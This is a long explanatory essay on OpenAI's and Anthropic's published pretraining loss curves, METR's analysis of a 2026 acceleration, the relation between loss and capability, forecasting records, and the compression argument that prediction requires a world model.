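OpenAI measured the losses on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Training data taken from the web often includes public benchmark questions or close variants, so a higher benchmark score may partly reflect memorization. Private code largely avoids this problem. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for tracking training runs, OpenAI was already judging GPT-4.5 this way, which makes it less likely that OpenAI chose the method in 2026 because it gave a flattering curve.

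overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the approximate losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The other values in the table come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology outlet. The last column is *e* raised to the power of minus the loss, which is the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean).

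| OpenAI model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

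All these losses are far below Chinchilla's loss of about 1.9 on general text. Code is easier to predict than prose because programs repeat variable names and follow a strict grammar.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly changed for almost three years. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which is consistent with OpenAI having built both on one base model and trained o1 further to reason. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that even GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had a loss little better than GPT-4's, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training. Press reports that something had stalled at OpenAI were therefore right.

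GPT-4.5 is the exception. It was much larger than other models released around the same time, and its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's. It disappointed as a product, especially next to models with better post-training, and many people took it as proof that scaling had failed, even though it was OpenAI's best predictor up to that point. Whether a fall of 0.028 was a good return depends on how much extra compute OpenAI used to get it.

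### The break in February 2026

Cotra and Denain of METR, which evaluates AI systems, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss falls by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, which starts in February 2026. They left out the unreleased model. Its loss is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's, so including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

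At these rates, loss fell by about 0.07 in the three and a quarter years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

The sevenfold figure is less certain than the break itself. At least seven of the 13 models came out before February 2026, so at most six determine the steeper slope. A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly, because almost all of the fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the first line started at GPT-4, it would be nearly flat and the ratio would be much larger. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

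### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. 机器之心 lists the values:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
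| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Unreleased internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These losses are about a third of OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The gap therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's models predict three times as well. The tokenizer is unlikely to account for the whole gap, since it would have to produce more than three times as many tokens from the same text. The rest must come mainly from the test data, and Techkoll reports METR's warning that the two companies used different datasets.

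Proportional changes are somewhat easier to compare, because if a company uses one tokenizer throughout, splitting the text more finely divides all its losses by about the same factor. Between March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, and November 2026, when both series end with an unreleased model, OpenAI's loss fell by 20% and Anthropic's by 28%. Anthropic's loss probably fell more partly because Claude 1 was a weaker model than GPT-4. The percentages also depend on how much of each dataset is unpredictable in principle, which nobody outside the companies knows.

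Anthropic's curve has no long flat stretch like OpenAI's, and its recent acceleration is milder. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, roughly twice as fast. However, this acceleration depends on including internal models. Loss fell by only 0.013 between the released models Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, and METR's fit for OpenAI used only released models. Techkoll reports that METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic, and attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat years, which make its later fall look steeper.

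### Could the break be a measurement error?

Some critics suspect that a change of tokenizer skews the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o used about 200,000. A larger vocabulary splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse relative to GPT-4 than it was.

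Suppose the new tokenizer needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-4o would improve on it by about 0.05 instead of 0.006. This would add 0.05 to the fall in loss before 2026 and raise the early rate from 0.022 to about 0.037 a year. The later rate would then be about four times the early rate instead of seven times.

This objection could shrink the ratio considerably, but it cannot explain the steep fall, which happened long after the switch. Tokenizers alone could have produced that fall only if OpenAI had adopted another tokenizer in 2026 that splits the same code into about 16% more tokens, and then failed to correct for it. The correction is simple, as several OpenAI researchers told Davidmanheim when he raised the problem of comparing companies. For instance, one can divide the total loss by the number of characters, which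 does not depend on the tokenizer.

The test set may also be too small, since OpenAI says it held out only a small amount of data, but random error is unlikely to matter much. Suppose the set has only 100,000 tokens and the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error of the average is then 1.5 divided by the square root of 100,000, or about 0.005. Tokens from the same file resemble one another, so the real error might be several times larger, but that is still well below a fall of 0.12. Much of the error also cancels out when comparing models, because all the models are tested on the same tokens.

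A small test set can also mislead in ways that would not show up as random error. It may represent only a few kinds of program, and a model could improve on those without improving much elsewhere. OpenAI also scored its old models on its current test set. If that set includes recent code, newer models have an advantage simply because their training data cover newer programming libraries.

Don't Worry About the Vase also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. The blog presents this as possible but unlikely. A fault in OpenAI's test could not have affected Anthropic's later figures, which come from different models and different data. Those figures support a real acceleration in 2026, but not the full factor of seven, because Anthropic's acceleration is milder and less clear.

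Kaplan's caveats apply to both series. He objects to basing a limit on loss partly because developers can change the loss without changing the final model's quality. According to 机器之心's summary of his argument, a developer could lower the learning rate differently at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the model less capable after reinforcement learning. Kaplan is concerned with deliberate or convenient manipulation, but companies also change these settings for ordinary reasons, so small differences in loss between successive models mean little.

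Scores for overall ability do not independently confirm the break. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, nor METR's index bends at the same time as OpenAI's loss. Both indexes also reflect post-training, so this mismatch is a less serious problem for the loss figures than it would be if ability depended on pretraining alone.

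### What could have caused it

A backlog of research and computing power is the explanation that best fits OpenAI's history. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely accounts for the break. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model codenamed Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research together and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

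OpenAI plausibly had time for one or more larger runs after Spud. The post infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would put the model five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three or four months. The post's null hypothesis is that such larger runs took place. It criticises METR for leaving this hypothesis out of its analysis, but does not claim to have proved it.

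Anthropic's curve is a rough test of this idea. If OpenAI's break came from releasing a backlog, a company that had kept improving its pretraining should show a much smaller break, and Anthropic does. A cause that affected the whole industry equally would have produced similar breaks at both companies. The backlog therefore probably explains much of why OpenAI's break was larger, but not the doubling of Anthropic's pace, if that is real.

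Larger training runs are part of the backlog explanation and could also have mattered by themselves. In 2025 companies lacked the chips for them. You estimated for Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of that year. GPT-4 had reportedly needed 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days, and a new chip was about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times larger would have taken around 800,000 new chips over the same period. Even a smaller run of 10²⁷ FLOP could have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them for experiments and serving customers. Reasoning training offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. Transformer therefore described the slowdown in pretraining as a pause, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's new data centres came into use at about the right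 time for the 2026 models, but the company has not published how much compute it used for each.

The effect of better data is harder to assess. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured data improvements in small models, but they doubt that these matter as much at the frontier. A company that filters its text strictly has so little left that it must train a large model on the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger, less selective collection. Patel and Han also did not test synthetic text. Their experiments make better data a credible cause of the 2026 fall, but do not show that it contributed.

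A change in the mix of training data could also lower OpenAI's figures. Raschka expects some pretraining gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. Since OpenAI tests its models on code, adding code to the training mix should lower the published loss even if the model gets no better at predicting novels or news. Coding assistants had become major products by 2026, so companies had a commercial reason to make this change. A second curve for ordinary prose would show how much of the fall is specific to code, but OpenAI did not publish one.

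Most importantly, AI systems may have begun to speed up the research itself. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

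The blogger nostalgebraist offers another reading in a comment added to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment. OpenAI's ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. If AI research assistance were speeding up an industry that had already accelerated, the leading scores should by now be rising at four times the original rate, but each company's rate has doubled only once. Anthropic's doubling might just be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, which came a year later there than at OpenAI.

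This weakens the case for AI assistance but doesn't explain the loss figures, because reasoning training doesn't change the base model's loss. It could affect that loss only indirectly, for example if reasoning models write better training text for later models.

Timing limits how much AI assistance can explain at OpenAI. If Spud was ready in March 2026 after a run of three or four months, OpenAI must have settled most of its design in 2025, before the rapid progress that METR measured at Anthropic had gone very far. AI assistance is a more plausible explanation for the models that followed. It could also have contributed indirectly, through one of the other causes. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who noted that AI systems could find many improvements in training data just by testing one mixture after another.

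The explanations lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. If loss keeps falling at 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models will reach that range about five or six months after GPT-6.2 Astra. But if the drop in 2026 came mostly from a backlog, the average rate since GPT-4, including the flat years, is a better guide. At that rate, about 0.041 a year, the models would reach the range a year and a half to two years after Astra. Pachocki thinks another rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

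### Progress over time and returns to compute

The two companies' curves show that pretraining has kept improving, which rules out the strongest claims from 2024 and 2025 that it was finished. But both curves plot loss against date, so they cannot show how much improvement each unit of compute produced.

A plot of loss against time can't show whether a scaling law held. Two companies could each lower their loss by 0.12 in nine months, one by using the same recipe with a thousand times as much compute, and the other by using the same amount of compute with much better data. Their curves would be identical. The first company's loss might match its scaling law's prediction exactly or be well above it, while the second company hasn't tested the law because it didn't increase compute. Raschka, who takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining isn't plateauing, still asks for the same plot with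 training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

Release dates also don't reliably show when pretraining took place. A company can release several models built on one base, as OpenAI appears to have done with GPT-4o and o1, and each release adds a point at the same height on the chart. During part of OpenAI's flat stretch, the company released few models based on new, larger pretraining runs. That is different from successively larger runs failing to lower the loss, although the chart would look the same if a company had tried such runs and abandoned them.

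Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress and thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. By comparison, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. So much of the fall in Anthropic's loss probably came from better methods and data rather than scale.

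Even exact figures for each run would leave out much of the cost. Kaplan says compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company may need thousands of earlier runs to learn how to make the final one cheap. An investor judging whether spending on AI still pays would have to count all of them, and neither company has published that total.

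## How much ability a fall in loss buys

Customers pay for working programs and correct answers, and no formula reliably predicts from a model's loss how well it will produce them. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, but OpenAI learned this only by building the model. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

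A fall in loss does not always raise a test score, partly because most tests count only whether the final answer is right. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option it considers most probable. It gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.50, so it chooses wrongly. A better model gives them 0.45 and 0.48. Its loss on the right answer is lower by 0.41, but it still chooses wrongly. A third model gives them 0.48 and 0.45, which lowers the loss by only another 0.06, and it chooses correctly. Over thousands of questions these sudden changes partly average out, and scores tend to rise as loss falls, but the rate differs from test to test.

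### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance but larger ones suddenly did well. For example, versions of GPT-3 could hardly do simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. Loss fell smoothly over the same range, so it did not seem to predict what a larger model would be able to do.

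Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method produced many of these sudden jumps in ability. If a sum has a five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right independently half the time gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, and at 95% it gets 77%. With partial credit for each digit, the scores rise steadily instead. A person who needs the whole answer to be correct would still see a sudden improvement.

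### Why small gains matter more in long tasks

The same multiplication applies to any task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length that the model completes half the time:

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Chance that a step succeeds | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
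| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In each row, accuracy rises by a tenth as much as in the row before, but the feasible task becomes about ten times longer. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of the feasible task.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that tests of short questions make progress look slower than it is. A model that starts at one step must raise its step accuracy from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96% to keep doubling the length of task it can complete. On a short test, these shrinking gains look like progress slowing down. Yann LeCun had drawn a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions, because *p*^*t* shrinks towards zero as a text gets longer.

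If a step consists of one decisive token, −ln *p* in the formula is the loss on that token, so the length completed half the time is 0.69 divided by the loss. Because success compounds across steps, each halving of the loss doubles this length, even though each halving is a smaller reduction than the last. But Pearce and Song's exponent implies that halving the reducible part of the loss takes about 50 times the compute. If the loss on decisive tokens falls at that rate, every doubling of task length also takes about 50 times the compute.

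### Where the assumption of independent errors fails

Sinha and colleagues tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number from −99 to 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers told the models to answer without writing out any working.

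All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed the task less than half the time once it was 15 turns long. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have completed a 69-turn task about half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, but Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

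The models fell short of the formula because their accuracy dropped as the task went on. To separate the effect of longer text from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' previous answers. When all of those answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. That effect nearly disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further when the researchers inserted wrong answers, and it kept falling as they inserted more. Larger models were no less susceptible to this second effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Pretraining is a plausible cause, because the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

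By contrast, reasoning versions of Qwen3, trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. Or they may not have used their earlier answers, which their written reasoning didn't mention.

A second experiment increased the number of words in a single turn to find the most that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 670 billion parameters, could not manage even four without writing out intermediate steps. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

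These results show that errors are not independent. Self-conditioning makes the longest task a model can complete shorter than the formula predicts, while self-correction makes it longer. A model that errs on one step in a hundred but repairs nine out of ten of its errors performs about as well as one with a step accuracy of 0.999, so it can complete tasks about ten times as long as it could without the repairs. Steps in real work also differ in difficulty. If a 500-step project includes one step that the model cannot do, the model will fail however reliable it is on the other 499. Sinha and colleagues therefore describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

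### Higher scores at the same loss

R1's advantage over V3 came from further training after pretraining, not from better pretraining. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes both, applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model, rewarding correct answers in the right format. DeepSeek later added curated examples, which improved the results.

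OpenAI's models show a larger gain. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are slightly closer, at 128.8 and 147.1. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table adds other pairs with similar losses, including two noted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*.

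| Earlier model | Later model | Pretraining loss | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | little difference | 126.2 → 153.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o3 (April 2025) | 0.904 → 0.902 | 128.8 → 147.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | same base model | 133.1 → 139.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | similar | 137.6 → 158.7 |

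Reinforcement learning produced much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, though o3 also uses far more computation per question because it writes out long reasoning before it answers. Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored about nine points higher, although some of that gain probably came from newer post-training.

A 20-point gain in ECI needn't mean the same increase in ability at both ends of the scale, because the points aren't natural units. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. People also choose what to test partly in response to the models of the time, so a change in benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of progress.

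The most systematic estimate of progress at a fixed loss is in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, published on 30 November 2026. Ivanov included every reasoning model with both an ECI score and a downloadable base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the available machine. The 19 models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

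Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on web text, code and miscellaneous documents, all written after the models' training data ended, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date:

ECI = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. The coefficient *c*, which gives the yearly gain among models with equal loss, came to 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9). Progress at a fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress (95% interval 35% to 75%).

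The type of text hardly affected the result, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's code-only figures.

Ivanov's figure is relevant to the common limits that Pachocki proposed. If the same ratio held at the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the ratio would be the same there, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into post-training.

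The 6.9 points include the effects of both reinforcement learning and everything else that improved with time, such as longer reasoning and better training examples copied from stronger models. Because all 19 are reasoning models, the estimate leaves out the substantial jump that came with the first of them. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, and by 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

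Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. Those three focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

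### Evidence that gains shrink with size and compute

Two studies from 2026 appear to contradict this optimistic picture. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The models had to add up lists of numbers, check whether brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string contained an odd number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The researchers made the problems harder by lengthening them, up to 500 items.

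The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with length, as it would if every item carried the same risk of error. For addition, the smallest model's success rate halved with about every 18 extra numbers, and the largest model's halved with about every 252. The length of list a model could manage grew as the 0.69th power of its number of parameters (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85), so doubling the parameters made it 1.61 times as long. Larger models needed about as many tokens as smaller ones to reach a correct answer.

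Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, while Sinha and colleagues saw no diminishing returns on a very similar task. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means. Laber and colleagues mean that doubling the parameters less than doubles capability. But each doubling multiplies capability by roughly the same factor, and the largest model handled lists about 14 times as long as the smallest model did. Neither study finds a size beyond which adding parameters stops helping.

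The study also provides little evidence about larger pretraining runs. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains, DeepSeek made these models by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced by R1, rather than pretraining them as a series. All five therefore learned from the same teacher model, and the 70-billion-parameter model comes from a different family than the smaller four. Laber and colleagues varied neither the amount of reinforcement learning nor the teacher. The models also had no tools, although a one-line program would solve any of the problems.

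In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a much broader sample of about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the benchmark score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. An S-shaped curve fits these scores well, rising with the logarithm of compute and then flattening. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this estimated score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

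On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones to within two percentage points. This suggests that better post-training had done little to raise the ceiling, meaning the best score a model could reach with a given amount of compute. The main exception was mathematics, where the ceiling kept rising. Post-training also helped more on mathematics and instruction-following, where base models scored well below the ceiling, than on knowledge tests, where they were already close to it.

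The flattening of these curves is weaker evidence of a limit on AI than it looks. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so the curve for any fixed benchmark must eventually flatten, even if models keep improving. An increase from 98% to 99% looks trivial on such a curve, but it halves the errors and could double the length of the tasks a model can complete. Zhang and colleagues also counted only pretraining compute, and they acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve. Reasoning models appear to have done this for mathematics.

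### Time horizons and forecasts in late 2026

METR measures progress on long tasks directly. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. METR originally estimated a doubling every 7 months (*METR Time Horizons*). The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

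Falling pretraining loss alone probably could not produce such growth. Effective compute, which combines larger runs with better methods, was growing about twelvefold a year, according to estimates that Forethought cites. If each doubling of task length needed 50 times the compute, as in the calculation above, the time horizon would double about every 19 months. The comparison is rough because METR measures tasks in human working time, not steps, and the loss on decisive tokens may fall faster than the average. Still, the gap between this rate and the observed one is wide enough to suggest that reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, better tool use and self-correction account for much of the growth.

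Progress is weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

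Forecasters nevertheless tended to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. In August 2025 Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected the time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

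The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' computer-checked solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Some forecasts instead overestimated progress, including *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by this point.

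This record is strong evidence against the view that AI progress was about to stall, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from pretraining. Todd attributes the progress to continued gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models act as agents.

### When models become good enough

A model can keep getting more capable without becoming much more valuable to most of its users. In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel (2026) compares language models to airliners. Before the Boeing 747, aircraft had grown faster and larger for decades, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Sixty years later, airliners still look much like the 747, because halving Atlantic crossing times wasn't worth the cost and the noise.

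Raffel accepts that scaling may continue to work, but points out that training costs are rising about fivefold a year while much smaller models can already do many everyday tasks. One of Raffel's examples is getting a taco recipe, which doesn't require a model that can settle an Erdős conjecture. In another, a programmer asked Anthropic's Fable to fix a small display bug, and the model built an elaborate system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and suggests that researchers concentrate on shrinking models that are already good enough.

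The argument is convincing for short tasks that models already do well, since a recipe can only get so much better. It is weaker for long tasks, where a small gain in reliability can determine whether the work gets finished. Demand for AI was still growing quickly when Raffel wrote. Todd notes that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

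Some of the quality of small models also comes from large ones. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained on answers from R1, DeepSeek's larger model, solved 72.6%. A company that wants a cheap, good-enough model may therefore still need someone to train an expensive one first.

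## Why prediction might, or might not, require a model of the world

The belief that next-token prediction produces a world model predates most experiments that test it and rests on an argument about compression. A system that predicts text well can also compress it, and the best way to compress text may be to represent whatever the text is about.

### The argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version in a 2023 interview with Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. Sutskever agreed that prediction is a matter of statistics, but argued that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them. For text this is mostly people, so a good enough predictor should be able to work out their thoughts, feelings and ideas. Pachocki relies on the same link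 between prediction and compression. The argument needs four premises:

1. A good predictor is a good compressor.
2. The shortest description of a large body of data exploits the process that produced the data.
3. The process that produced human text includes the world that people write about.
4. Training brings language models close enough to the best possible compression for this to matter.

Prediction and compression are mathematically linked, even when the size of the model is counted, because the model's weights, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes, don't have to be stored. Two computers that run the same training program on the same text have identical weights at every step. The first computer can therefore encode the next token with the current model and send it to the second, which decodes it, and then both train on it. The compressed file contains only the training program and the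 encoded tokens.

Arithmetic illustrates the premise about the shortest description. Suppose a file lists a million correct sums. Using shorter codes for common digits saves a little space, but a program that can add doesn't need to store the answers.

The immediate cause of a text is its writer, which weakens the argument that predicting text requires a model of the world. To predict posts on a flat-Earth forum, a model has to represent what flat-Earthers believe, and information about the Earth's actual shape helps much less. Kaplan describes loss more narrowly than Sutskever does, as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. According to *Learning is Forgetting; LLM Training As Lossy Compression*, models retain only the information in their training data that is relevant to their objective. Pretraining does not reward a model for representing facts about the world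 that make no difference to what anyone writes.

The weakest premise is the last one. A perfect predictor has to distinguish any two situations that lead to different text, however rarely they occur, but real language models are at best good predictors, which can ignore most of these differences. Nobody can yet prove that a nearly perfect predictor has a nearly correct model of the world. The newsletter Turing Post quotes Pachocki as writing in September 2026 that "we do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization". Sutskever has also become more cautious, saying in a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

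### What a perfect predictor has to track

The field of computational mechanics makes the argument exact for perfect predictors. For example, suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and prints a 1 or a 0 at each step. The probability of a 1 is 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B. After printing each symbol, the machine switches states with probability 0.2. An observer knows these rules and sees the symbols but not the states.

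Let *b* be the probability, given the symbols so far, that the machine will be in state A when it prints the next one. This is the observer's belief state (the term doesn't imply a conscious mind). The chance that the next symbol is 1 is

*p* = 0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*) = 0.1 + 0.8*b*

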